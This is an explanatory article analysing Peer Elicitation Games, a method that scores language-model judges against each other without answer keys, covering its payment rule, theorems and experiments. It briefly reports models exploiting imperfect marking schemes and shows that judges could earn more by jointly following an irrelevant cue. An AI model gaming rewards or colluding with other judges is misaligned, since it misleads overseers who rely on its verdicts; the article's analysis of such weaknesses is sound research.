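# Peer Elicitation Games: Rewarding Truthful Language Models Without Ground-Truth Labels

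## How the game pays for honest judgments without an answer key

Peer Elicitation Games (PEG) is a method for getting more truthful judgments out of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, without using ground-truth labels, meaning answers already known to be correct. Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025). One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others, the discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. A formula scores each discriminator by comparing its verdicts with those of the other discriminators, and the scores change how each discriminator judges later answers. The scores are called "payments", a term from economics, though no money is involved.

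Most ways of testing or improving a language model need someone who can mark its work, but for hard tasks there is often nobody who can. The method responds to this shortage. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen note that the shortage is worst when the model under test is strong, and that models have exploited marking schemes built on imperfect supervision. Even where people know the answers, writing them down for thousands of questions is expensive.

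Economists and computer scientists studied the same problem earlier, with people instead of models. A website that collects restaurant reviews, for example, can't check whether a reviewer really disliked the soup. Waggoner and Chen (2014) call this setting "information elicitation without verification" in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) explains the problems with the obvious fixes. A flat fee per review rewards people who click through without thinking. Spot checks require correct answers for at least some of the questions. Paying people for agreeing with the majority discourages those who expect to be in the minority from answering honestly.

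### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a solution called "peer prediction" in 2005. It relies on the fact that one person's information usually helps predict another's. For example, a diner who had a bad meal has learned something about the restaurant, and so about what the next diner will probably say. A review website can therefore use the first diner's review to predict the second diner's, and pay the first diner according to how accurate the prediction is. If the second diner is honest, the first diner does best by being honest too, because a false review would produce a worse prediction. This holds even if the first diner's opinion is unusual.

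However, the website must know beforehand how diners' opinions relate to one another. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids that requirement by also asking each person to predict how everyone else will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the crowd predicted. But its guarantee requires an infinite number of participants, as Kong points out, and everyone has to supply the extra prediction.

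Later designs removed the need for forecasts by asking each person a batch of similar questions. The pattern of answers could then be used to measure how closely two people's reports were related. Dasgupta and Ghosh built the first such design in 2013, for yes-or-no questions, and assumed that people's honest answers are positively correlated. Designs that dropped this assumption needed, strictly speaking, infinitely many questions to make honesty the best policy regardless of what other people did, even if the designer already knew how people's answers were related. Kong's design needs only two participants and twice as many questions as there are answer options, so four questions when the options are "yes" and "no". PEG uses Kong's payment rule almost unchanged, with language models in place of people.

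### Why agreement is not enough

PEG also builds on the consensus game, which Jacob and colleagues published in 2023. That game has one generator and one discriminator. The generator receives a question and an instruction to answer it correctly or incorrectly. The discriminator sees the question and the answer, then guesses which instruction the generator received. Both earn a reward when the guess is right, and the hope is that they settle on answers that the generator tends to produce and the discriminator tends to accept.

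Chen and colleagues object that the generator and discriminator can just as well agree on a false answer. Their example is a multiple-choice question about the capital of France. The generator, told to answer correctly, picks London. The discriminator favours Paris, so its honest verdict would be "incorrect". But both players are rewarded when the verdict matches the instruction, so they earn the reward only if the discriminator calls London "correct".

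A simpler case shows what is wrong with agreement as a target. Take two judges who say "correct" to everything. They agree every time, they earn the maximum, and their verdicts contain no information at all. If one of them started reading the answers and marking the bad ones down, that judge would earn less. (In fairness to Jacob and colleagues, their game also penalises both players for moving far from their starting behaviour, which limits this kind of drift. The reward for agreement still doesn't distinguish an informed match from an empty one.)

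What PEG needs instead is a payment rule that is incentive compatible, meaning that truthful reporting earns the most, given that the others report truthfully. Chen and colleagues write $c_i$ for discriminator $i$'s own judgment of an answer (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), $r_i$ for the verdict it actually reports, and $c_{-i}$ for the judgments of everyone else. The condition on the payment $u_i$ is then

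$$u_i(c_i, c_{-i}) \ \ge\ u_i(r_i, c_{-i})$$

for every possible report $r_i$. In the London example the inequality fails, since the false report earns more.

Under this definition, a report is truthful if it matches the discriminator's own judgment. A discriminator that believes London is the capital of France and marks "London" as correct has reported truthfully. Accuracy is a separate measure, the share of verdicts that match the ground-truth label. The paper's illustration blurs this distinction by labelling PEG's outcome "Truthful and Correct Answer!", although the inequality concerns only truthfulness.

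### One round of the game

Each round starts with a batch of questions, eight in the experiments. As in the consensus game, each question comes with an instruction to answer correctly or incorrectly. Chen and colleagues call this instruction a "correctness label", but it records only what the prompt requested, not the ground truth. The prompt ends in "Answer:" to request a correct answer and "Incorrect Answer:" to request an incorrect one. After the generator responds, each discriminator receives the question and the proposed answer and replies with a single letter, A for correct or B for incorrect. The discriminators run on different base models and do not receive one another's verdicts.

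Next comes the payment. PEG splits the batch into two halves, in any way at all. For each half and each pair of discriminators $i$ and $j$, it counts how often the two gave each combination of verdicts and enters the counts in a two-by-two table, the co-report matrix:

$$M^{ij} = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $a$ is the number of answers that both marked correct and $d$ the number that both marked incorrect. The other two entries count disagreements: in $b$ cases only $i$ said "correct", and in $c$ cases only $j$ did. The determinant of the table is $ad - bc$. Discriminator $i$'s payment multiplies the determinants of the two halves and adds up the products over all the other discriminators:

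$$p_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \det\!\left(M^{ij}_1\right)\cdot\det\!\left(M^{ij}_2\right)$$

Because the determinant multiplies $a$ by $d$, $ad$ is above zero only if the two discriminators agree that some answers are good and that others are bad. Unlike plain agreement, the determinant doesn't reward a discriminator for always reporting "correct", because its whole bottom row is then zeros and the determinant is zero whatever the peer reports. More generally, the determinant is zero whenever $i$'s mix of verdicts is the same on the answers $j$ accepted as on those $j$ rejected, meaning that $i$'s verdicts give no information about $j$'s. With probabilities in place of counts, the determinant for yes-or-no reports is the covariance of the two reports. Kong calls its absolute value determinant mutual information, or DMI.

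### Eight answers, worked through

Suppose there are eight answers, four in each half, and a single peer that reports 1, 1, 0, 0 in both halves. The table shows what a discriminator earns under five ways of reporting.

| Discriminator's reports | First half | Second half | Determinants | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the peer throughout | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| Differs on one answer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 and 4 | 8 |
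| Always says "correct" | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every verdict | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −4 and −4 | 16 |
| Reverses the first half only | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −4 and 4 | −16 |

In the top row, the co-report matrix has a 2 in each agreement cell and zeros elsewhere, so each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. Because this peer's answers are evenly split, each disagreement lowers the determinant for its half by 2. One disagreement therefore halves the payment, and two in the same half reduce it to zero, even though the discriminators still agree on six of the eight answers. Each additional peer adds a separate term to the payment. If a third discriminator said "correct" to everything, its term would be 0 and the discriminator in the top row would still earn 16.

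The reversed verdicts earn as much as the matching ones because two negative determinants multiply to a positive number. In Kong's eleven-question example of this effect, two people's answers run in opposite directions, the determinants are −6 and −4, and the payment is 24. Kong intended this, because some people have opposite tastes, and an honest person shouldn't earn less for having tastes opposite to a peer's. The drawback is that the rule measures how much two sets of reports reveal about each other but not whether they match or are reversed.

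The bottom row matters for a claim in the paper. Chen and colleagues write that, thanks to the split into halves, "the payment is always non-negative". A payment of −16 shows that this can't be true of every single payment. What is true, and what Kong proves, is that the *expected* payment is non-negative. The two halves contain different questions, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. As long as a discriminator follows the same strategy on every question, both averages have the same sign, and the expected payment works out as

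$$\mathbb{E}[p_i] = k \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{DMI}^2(i,j)$$

where $k$ is a positive constant that depends only on the number of questions in each half (144 when each half has four). A square can't be negative. The slip does no damage to the incentive argument, which concerns averages anyway, but it does mean that two honest discriminators with noisy verdicts will sometimes end a round below zero.

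The rule splits the batch and multiplies the two halves' determinants because squaring a single determinant would reward noise. Suppose a discriminator flips a coin for each verdict and is scored against the peer above. Its determinant in a half would be 0 on average, but in any given half it would usually be a little above or below 0. Squaring that deviation would give a positive payment, 4 on average. When the rule multiplies the determinants from two separate halves, the deviations are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, and the coin-flipper's expected payment is exactly 0.

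The rule can only reward discriminators for telling good answers from bad, so each half needs some of both. If the generator gets all four answers in a half right, and two excellent discriminators both judge them correct, the co-report matrix has a 4 in one corner and zeros everywhere else, so the determinant and the payment are both 0. Even when good and bad answers are equally likely and the two discriminators always agree, the expected payment is 9, compared with 16 if both halves were evenly split between good and bad answers. The instruction to answer some questions incorrectly probably helps, since it supplies bad answers that a strong generator would seldom produce by itself.

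### From payments to new verdicts

A payment does nothing until something responds to it. In PEG, the response is an update rule called online mirror descent, which shifts probability, step by step, towards the reports that earned more. A discriminator's policy for a question $x$ and an answer $y$ is a pair of probabilities, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". The update is

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(v \mid x, y)\ \propto\ \pi_i^{\text{old}}(v \mid x, y)\,\exp\!\left[\eta\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial \pi_i^{\text{old}}(v \mid x, y)}\right]$$

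where $v$ is a verdict, $u_i$ is the expected payment, and $\eta$ is the step size, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. In words: multiply each verdict's probability by a factor that grows with what the verdict earns, then rescale so that the two probabilities add up to one.

In a small example using the eight answers above, the peer's reports stay fixed and the discriminator matches them on the last seven answers. The peer marked the first answer correct. For that answer, the discriminator receives a payment of 16 if it says "correct" and 8 if it says "incorrect". If it starts with a probability of 0.6 on "correct", one update raises that to about 0.77 and a second to about 0.88. After ten updates, the number used in the experiments, the probability would be close to 1.

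If the same discriminator starts at 0.4, leaning towards "incorrect", one update takes it to about 0.6 and flips its verdict. This corrects an error if the peer was right about that answer and creates one if the peer was wrong, and the reward does not distinguish the two cases. The vocabulary of honest reporting also fits the discriminator only loosely. A human reviewer has an opinion and then decides what to say, but the discriminator has only the pair of probabilities, so the update changes its judgment and its report together. In their formal description, Chen and colleagues do confine each policy to a small neighbourhood around a reference policy, such as truthful reporting.

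After updating the discriminators, PEG rewards the generator according to their majority verdict on each answer. The generator scores 1 if the verdict matches its instruction and 0 otherwise, so it gains when most discriminators accept an answer it was told to get right, or reject one it was told to get wrong. PEG then updates the generator's policy with the same kind of update it used for the discriminators. The generator's reward uses only the majority vote, not the determinants, so its accuracy depends on the discriminators' judgments.

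### What "training-free" means

Chen and colleagues call PEG "training-free", although the method consists largely of repeated updates. In their abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, they keep the term and add that PEG works "without supervision or fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. PEG's updates change something other than these weights.

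The best evidence that PEG's updates are arithmetic on stored probabilities is the paper's account of its hardware. In the first stage, a large data-centre processor (an NVIDIA A100) ran the models over the questions and extracted their initial policies, at about 2.2 questions per second. In the second stage, PEG's updates ran on a much weaker gaming card and took under 20 seconds for every dataset. At the speed of the first stage, 20 seconds is enough to put about 44 questions to a model, and the smallest benchmark has 448, so the second stage can't have involved running the models again, let alone retraining them.

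The timings point clearly to fixed weights in the experiments as run, but other parts of the paper fit that reading less well. The pseudocode in the appendix takes each model's parameters as input, computes gradients with respect to them and returns "final parameters", as ordinary training would. The formal description also suggests starting from a fine-tuned model as a practical way to keep policies close to truthful reporting.

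This means PEG needs little compute once the probabilities have been obtained, but it has two limits. First, a service that returns only text doesn't provide those probabilities, though one could estimate them by asking the same question many times. Second, the game improves only the stored probabilities for particular questions, not the models themselves. A new question needs a new extraction and a new set of updates, and a discriminator given an old question in a fresh conversation would judge it just as it did before the game. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has several models answer in turn and fine-tunes them towards their combined answer, also without labels.

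## What the truthfulness theorems prove and what they assume

Chen and colleagues state three results about PEG. Lemma 1 concerns the payment rule alone. With at least two discriminators and at least four questions in a round, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning it earns on average at least as much as any other way of reporting, whatever the other discriminators do. The other two results are about learning. Theorem 2 bounds each discriminator's regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned, and the bound grows only as the square root of the number of updates. By Theorem 3, the policies converge to a truthful Nash equilibrium, where no participant gains by changing strategy alone.

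Lemma 1 is the best-supported result because it is Kong's theorem applied to language models. The learning theorems need further assumptions, and PEG's payment rule doesn't satisfy all of them.

### Why distorting a verdict doesn't pay

In Kong's model, each participant forms a private judgment and then reports according to a fixed rule. For yes-or-no questions, a discriminator's rule is to report "correct" with probability $p$ after judging an answer correct and with probability $q$ after judging it incorrect. Truthful reporting means $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. A discriminator that ignores its own judgment has $p = q$.

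The report can be related to a peer's report only through the discriminator's own judgment. The table of joint probabilities for the reports is therefore the table for the judgments multiplied by the reporting rule, also written as a matrix. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, which gives

$$\mathrm{DMI}(\text{report};\ \text{peer}) = |p - q| \cdot \mathrm{DMI}(\text{judgment};\ \text{peer}).$$

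Since $|p - q|$ can't exceed 1, misreporting a judgment never raises DMI. A discriminator that reverses one verdict in ten at random has $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, so its DMI falls to 80% of the honest value. Its expected payment depends on the square of DMI, so it falls to 64%. Only truthful reporting and complete reversal reach the maximum.

The game uses counts instead of probabilities, so the proof needs a second step. In the co-report matrix, $ad$ is the number of ways to pick one answer that both discriminators accepted and another that both rejected. Likewise, $bc$ counts pairs of opposite disagreements. On average, each ordered pair of different questions contributes exactly the determinant of the probability table. Four questions make 4 × 3 = 12 such pairs, so the average determinant for a half of four is 12 times that of the probability table. A half with one question has no pairs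 and always yields zero, so a round needs at least four questions. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proves the same minimum for any rule that gives no reward for unrelated reports and never rewards garbling. With fewer than four yes-or-no questions, the average reward under such a rule is always zero.

### Similar questions, one strategy

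The lemma requires the questions in a batch to be alike, meaning that the discriminators' judgments follow the same joint probabilities on each. Chen and colleagues write that they enforce this by presenting the same subjects and problems in every round. That makes the rounds similar to each other, but it doesn't make the eight questions within a round similar. However, Kong requires only that the questions look alike before anyone has read them, so a random draw from a single pool qualifies even if some questions turn out to be much harder than others.

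The truthfulness proof also requires each discriminator to apply one reporting rule to every question. Chen and colleagues defend this by saying that the tasks are structurally identical, with "no task-specific information to adapt to". But PEG updates a discriminator's policy separately for each question and answer.

Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, worked out part of what happens without this condition. In that paper, a participant can see all its judgments in a batch before choosing any of its reports, something like a teacher who avoids failing every essay in a pile. The main result is that truthful reporting is still a best response as long as the peers each stick to one rule, so universal honesty remains an equilibrium.

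The smallest version of the game has two questions in each half. If a discriminator judges the four answers correct, incorrect, incorrect and incorrect, honest reports always earn zero, because the two verdicts in the second half are the same. Changing the last verdict to "correct" makes a payment possible. But the discriminator judged the last two answers the same, so its peer is as likely to split them the opposite way as the same way, and the average gain is zero.

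However, honesty is no longer dominant once strategies can span questions, so the phrase "whatever the other discriminators do" has to be dropped. In Frongillo's counterexample, the peer ignores the answers and always reports correct, incorrect, correct, incorrect. Against this peer, an honest discriminator earns zero on average, while one that reports the same pattern earns 1 every time. Two discriminators that both report this pattern earn 1 each, compared with 1/4 for two honest ones that always agree. With PEG's eight questions, the figures are 16 and 9.

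PEG's updates depart further from the model than Frongillo's strategies do. In both Frongillo's and Kong's analyses, participants know only their own judgments, and Kong specifies that they don't communicate. PEG updates repeatedly on the same batch, so each discriminator's policy comes to depend on its peers' verdicts on those questions. This is how the discriminator that started at 0.4 in the earlier example flipped its verdict. A report that depends on a peer's verdict is no longer a garbled version of the discriminator's own judgment, so the multiplication step in the proof doesn't apply to it. This is probably the most serious gap between Lemma 1 and the method as run.

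### Shared mistakes

Chen and colleagues also assume that the discriminators' judgments are independent given the truth. This means that once we know whether an answer is right, knowing that one discriminator misjudged it doesn't help predict whether another did. They argue that this holds "naturally", because the discriminators are separate models that process their inputs separately. Running the models separately prevents them from copying each other during the run, but they can still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same text, and language models' training text overlaps heavily.

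Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% on the second (13% by chance). Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they had neither in common.

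PEG's discriminators aren't an especially diverse group by these standards. One is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from Alibaba's Qwen family, another is a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, and the third is also from DeepSeek. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also the generator, so it judges its own answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested this same model as a judge, asking it to mark answers right or wrong without an answer key. It gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled its own, with a correlation of 0.60 after adjusting for those models' actual accuracy.

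More recent studies also found that models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Shared errors also make majority votes less accurate. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate and the best single model was 90.5% accurate, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

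This does not formally affect Lemma 1, because Kong's proof of truthfulness never uses independence given the truth. Kong's paper uses that condition in a separate part, to rank participants by the quality of their information. If mistakes are independent and at least three participants are informative, those whose reports reveal more about the truth earn more on average. When participants share mistakes, more accurate reports no longer reliably earn more.

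The table shows how severe the problem is for pairs of judges with four questions in each half and half of the answers correct. Each expected payment is the square of 12 times the determinant. The calculation assumes that each judge is equally likely to err on correct and incorrect answers.

| Pair of judges | Accuracy of each | Determinant | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 80% | 0.09 | 1.17 |
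| Mistakes correlated at 0.39 | 80% | 0.153 | 3.35 |
| Identical mistakes | 80% | 0.25 | 9 |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0.25 | 9 |
| Both report the same irrelevant cue | 50% | 0.25 | 9 |

The second row uses a correlation of 0.39, the average between pairs of judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. This correlation nearly triples the payment without making either judge more accurate. The last row needs only a feature that both judges can see and that divides the answers evenly, such as whether an answer is long or short. The payment there is almost eight times that for honest, independent judgment at 80% accuracy.

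With three judges, as in PEG, the most accurate judge can earn the lowest reward. Suppose two judges are 60% accurate and make identical mistakes, while the third is 90% accurate and errs independently. The two weaker judges earn about 9.2 each, and the third earns about 0.46. The majority vote is right only 60% of the time, because the two weaker judges always vote together.

A single discriminator would gain nothing by switching to an irrelevant cue while its peers stayed honest, because their verdicts would be unrelated to the cue. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but so is following the cue together, which can yield a higher reward. Kong's guarantee that honesty yields the highest reward overall excludes this case by assuming that reports depend only on the private judgment. Kong does mention "cheap signals", such as the first letter of a question, as a problem.

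### Judgments with degrees of confidence

The formal model treats a private judgment as a 1 or a 0, and Chen and colleagues do not defend this choice separately. But a language model's judgment comes in degrees. A discriminator might give "correct" a probability of 0.95 for one answer and 0.55 for another, and it has to choose a cut-off to turn these probabilities into verdicts. "Truthful" then has no single meaning, because a strict judge and a lenient one can use different cut-offs and both report honestly.

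Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, asked which cut-offs last when judges care about their payments. Under the DMI rule, a cut-off $\tau$ can be an equilibrium only if

$$\Pr[\text{peer's signal} \le \tau \mid \text{own signal} = \tau] = \Pr[\text{peer's signal} \le \tau],$$

so a judge exactly on the borderline must expect its peer to reject this answer as often as any other. Suppose confidence follows a bell curve and the designer announces a cut-off well above the middle. A judge just below the cut-off has still seen a better answer than average. Its peer is therefore more likely than usual to say "correct", and the judge earns more by saying "correct" as well. The cut-off drifts down until it reaches the median, where the judges accept half the answers and reject half, whatever share is really right. Lopsided curves shift the resting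 point, and curves with three or more well-separated peaks can have several, but the designer doesn't control the shape of the curve.

Even with the cut-off at the median, a judge's best reply isn't always honest. In one of Frongillo and colleagues' examples, the cut-off is 0 and a judge's signals for four answers are 10, −10, −10 and −1. Honest verdicts earn nothing, because the last two verdicts are the same. If the judge accepts the fourth answer, it earns about 0.28 on average, since its peer may well have accepted it too and is almost certain to agree about the other three. The reassuring result about strategies that span questions therefore fails when confidence is graded.

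Finer verdicts also require more questions. Under Kong's 2026 bounds, a five-point scale would need at least ten per round. If one judge used five points and its peer only two, no such rule could give the first judge a non-zero expected payment, however many questions they answered.

### Do the updates converge on the truth?

For a discriminator, the bound in Theorem 2 is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt2-1}\,M\sqrt{2K\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi^{(1)}\right)T}.$$

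$T$ is the number of updates, $K$ is the number of questions, and $M$ is a cap on how steeply the reward changes with the policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the starting policy $\pi^{(1)}$ is from the best fixed policy $\pi^*$. Because the bound on total regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, quadrupling the number of updates halves the bound on average regret per update.

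The regret bound is too loose to be of much use after only ten updates. In the earlier example, the reward was 16 for a verdict of "correct" and 8 for "incorrect", and the discriminator started at 0.6. With those values, $M$ is at least 17.9 and the divergence is 0.51. For eight questions and ten updates, the bound on average regret is about 55 per update, but the reward from a single peer never exceeds 16. The bound would fall below 16 only after about 120 updates.

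Both the bound and the convergence theorem also assume that the payment is concave near a truthful policy, meaning that it curves downwards. PEG's expected payment curves upwards there, because it is proportional to $(p-q)^2$ when each discriminator uses one rule throughout. With $q = 0$, reducing $p$ from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.8 takes the payment from 100% to 81% to 64% of its maximum, so the second reduction lowers the payment by less than the first. Chen and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that truthful reporting maximises the payment and that policies stay close to it, but a function can reach its maximum at the edge of its range while curving upwards. Treating each question as a separate learner could restore the regret bound, since the payment is linear in any single question's probability. The bound would then compare the discriminator only with policies that change one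 verdict at a time.

Another problem with Theorem 3 is that its proof shows only that a concave payment has a "monotone" slope for each player taken alone, but then asserts the much stronger property of strict monotonicity for the whole game. Roughly, strict monotonicity means that when all the players move at once, their incentives pull them back towards a single point. Concavity for each player doesn't guarantee this. For example, two players might each pick a number and both earn the product. Each player's payoff is linear, and therefore concave, in its own number, but a high choice by one encourages a high choice by the other, and a low choice encourages a low one. PEG's discriminators are in a similar position because each pair shares the same payment, and each discriminator gains more from being informative when its peer is informative.

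Strict monotonicity would also allow at most one equilibrium, but PEG has several. In one, all discriminators reverse their verdicts, which earns the same reward as honest reporting. In another, they all give constant reports, and none can gain any reward by changing only its own. The theorem's "unique Nash equilibrium" can therefore be unique only within a neighbourhood of truthful reporting, and the guarantee covers only discriminators that start there.

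A weaker claim does hold in Kong's model. Against an informative peer, a discriminator with $p$ above $q$ earns more by raising $p$ and lowering $q$, so small updates move it towards the truth. If $p$ starts below $q$, the same updates move it towards complete reversal. But this argument requires one reporting rule for all questions. PEG updates each question separately, adjusting each verdict according to what the peers reported about that answer, so the final verdicts depend on which discriminators were right at the start. Theorem 3 also requires step sizes that shrink over unlimited updates, whereas the experiments used a fixed step size and stopped after ten updates.

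## What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues tested whether the updates make verdicts more accurate, which the theorems don't show. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge come from a collection of 7,787 science questions. MMLU covers the humanities, social sciences and sciences, and GPQA has 448 very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

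All the models were small, with about seven billion weights each. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ("Qwen" below) was both the generator and one of the discriminators. The other discriminators were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ("DeepSeek-Qwen") and deepseek-llm-7b-chat ("DeepSeek-LLM").

The theory is about verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect", but the scores appear to measure how often the discriminators choose the right option. A discriminator can rank the options for a question by how likely it finds each one to be correct, and its top option counts as its answer. The three discriminators vote, and accuracy is the share of questions on which the winning option matches the ground-truth label. Guessing among four options would therefore score about 25%, not the 50% expected from guessing between two verdicts.

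Chen and colleagues compare PEG with four baselines, which also take a majority vote among the three models. Generative ranking picks the option to which each model assigns the highest probability when given the question. Discriminative ranking shows the model each option as a proposed answer and picks the one with the highest probability of being labeled correct, which is effectively PEG before any updates. Mutual information ranking multiplies those two probabilities. Equilibrium ranking uses the discriminator from the consensus game, after it has learned to agree with the generator.

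The table gives the majority-vote accuracies from the May 2025 version of the paper.

| Test | Best baseline | PEG | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.61% (mutual information) | 91.78% | 3.17 | 3.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.03% (mutual information) | 87.01% | 8.98 | 11.5% |
| MMLU | 59.98% (generative) | 70.73% | 10.75 | 17.9% |
| GPQA | 18.08% (generative) | 22.54% | 4.46 | 24.7% |

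PEG scores highest on all four tests. Chen and colleagues report an improvement of "over 10%" on existing methods, without saying whether they mean percentage points or relative gains. The gain exceeds 10 percentage points only on MMLU. The relative gain exceeds 10% on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GPQA, though the GPQA figure is large mainly because the baseline is so low.

### The weaker discriminators catch up

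The results for individual discriminators, before and after the updates, show where the gains come from.

| Test | Qwen | DeepSeek-Qwen | DeepSeek-LLM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.43 → 90.89 | 70.48 → 91.73 | 76.30 → 91.44 | 84.18 → 91.78 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.91 → 85.04 | 57.18 → 86.15 | 59.83 → 85.98 | 70.68 → 87.01 |
| MMLU | 62.72 → 68.19 | 42.38 → 69.04 | 46.23 → 68.71 | 50.75 → 70.73 |
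| GPQA | 16.07 → 22.77 | 15.18 → 20.09 | 17.41 → 23.66 | 9.15 → 22.54 |

On ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek-Qwen gains 29 points and Qwen gains 2. The gap between the highest and lowest scores among the three discriminators shrinks from almost 26 points to about 1. On ARC-Easy and MMLU, two weak discriminators also rise to roughly the level of the strong one.

In Chen and colleagues' table, Qwen starts with the highest accuracy on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU and finishes with the lowest on all three. Their discussion says the opposite, calling Qwen the weakest model at the start and the most accurate at the end. The final majority vote beats the best updated discriminator by 0.05 points on ARC-Easy, 0.86 on ARC-Challenge and 1.69 on MMLU, and does worse than two of the three discriminators on GPQA, although they describe it as "a notable accuracy gain over any single model".

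Qwen alone, before any updates, is a more demanding comparison. It beats every baseline in the first table except on GPQA, because two weaker models can outvote it in the baselines. PEG outscores Qwen alone by 1.35 points on ARC-Easy, 4.10 on ARC-Challenge and 8.01 on MMLU. These improvements are real but much smaller than the headline ones. In PEG's favour, someone without an answer key may not know which of the three models is best, and PEG matched or beat the best one without that information.

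### Shared knowledge or a shared verdict?

Chen and colleagues say the gains arise because payments for truthful reporting draw out the models' "latent capabilities" and because the models learn from one another's confident, truthful signals. The gains may instead arise because PEG is an ensemble, a way of pooling several models' opinions. The weaker discriminators would then improve because the updates move them towards a verdict they share with the stronger one.

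The update rule itself favours the ensemble explanation. Take an answer $k$ in one half of a batch, and let $n$ be the number of answers in that half. For yes-or-no verdicts, the determinant $ad - bc$ equals $na - (a+b)(a+c)$, so its expected value changes in a straight line with any single probability. Working through the update then gives the change in discriminator $i$'s log-odds of saying "correct" (the logarithm of the probability of "correct" divided by that of "incorrect"):

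$$\eta\, n \sum_{j \neq i} \left(p_{jk} - \bar p_j\right) D_{ij}$$

Here $p_{jk}$ is the probability that peer $j$ assigns to "correct" for this answer, $\bar p_j$ is the peer's average over the half, and $D_{ij}$ is the expected determinant for the two discriminators in the other half. If the two tend to agree in that other half, peer $j$ moves $i$ towards accepting this answer when $p_{jk} > \bar p_j$.

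Confident peers influence a discriminator's update much more than less confident ones. Suppose that in each half, one discriminator gives "correct" a probability of 0.95 for two answers and 0.05 for the other two, while two others give 0.55 and 0.45 for the same answers. For either of the less confident discriminators, the confident peer contributes 4 × 0.45 × 0.36, or about 0.65, to the sum before the step size is applied. The other less confident one contributes 4 × 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.008. The confident peer's contribution is 81 times as large, whereas a plain vote would count the two peers equally.

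This could explain how PEG gets 87.01% on ARC-Challenge when a plain vote of the same discriminators gets 70.68%. If Qwen is usually both more confident and right, the updates will let it override the other two discriminators when they are less confident. The updates could also let a confident discriminator override the others when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues don't publish the starting probabilities, which would settle whether Qwen overrode the others in this way.

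The two explanations partly overlap. If a discriminator gives the right answer a probability of 0.45, its verdict is "incorrect", but the probability still contains useful information that pooling can bring out. The running times indicate, however, that the updates only adjust stored probabilities. If so, no model re-evaluates any question, and the final verdicts come entirely from the three sets of starting probabilities. "Learning from each other" would then mean only that the models' probabilities move closer together.

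### Eight questions, before and after

An appendix shows the discriminators' verdicts on eight ARC-Challenge questions, six of which the generator answered correctly. The majority verdict was right on five of the eight answers before the updates and on six afterwards.

| Generator's answer on | Right or wrong | Majority before | Majority after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of how organisms are related | right | reject | accept |
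| A learned behaviour | wrong | accept | accept |
| Mass after a chemical reaction | right | accept | accept |
| Showing that air takes up space | right | accept | accept |
| The origin of Mount St. Helens | right | accept | accept |
| A living and a nonliving thing | right | reject | accept |
| What cracks the ice on Europa | wrong | reject | accept |
| Using a nonrenewable resource | right | accept | accept |

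On a question about Jupiter's moon Europa, the majority verdict changed from right to wrong. The generator's answer, that tectonic movements crack the moon's ice, was incorrect. Qwen and DeepSeek-LLM initially rejected it, while DeepSeek-Qwen accepted it. After the updates, all three accepted it.

After the updates, the majority accepts all eight answers and scores six out of eight, as would a judge that always said "correct". Qwen and DeepSeek-Qwen did end up saying "correct" to all eight, which is the kind of uninformative agreement the determinant rule was supposed to discourage. The rule gives no reward for such agreement. If these questions formed a single batch, all three discriminators would have ended with a reward of zero, however PEG split the batch.

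In the sample, pairs of discriminators agree in 18 of 24 comparisons both before and after, which doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim of "improved agreement". DeepSeek-LLM comes to disagree with the others on one question where it had agreed with them, and on another question all of them reverse their verdicts.

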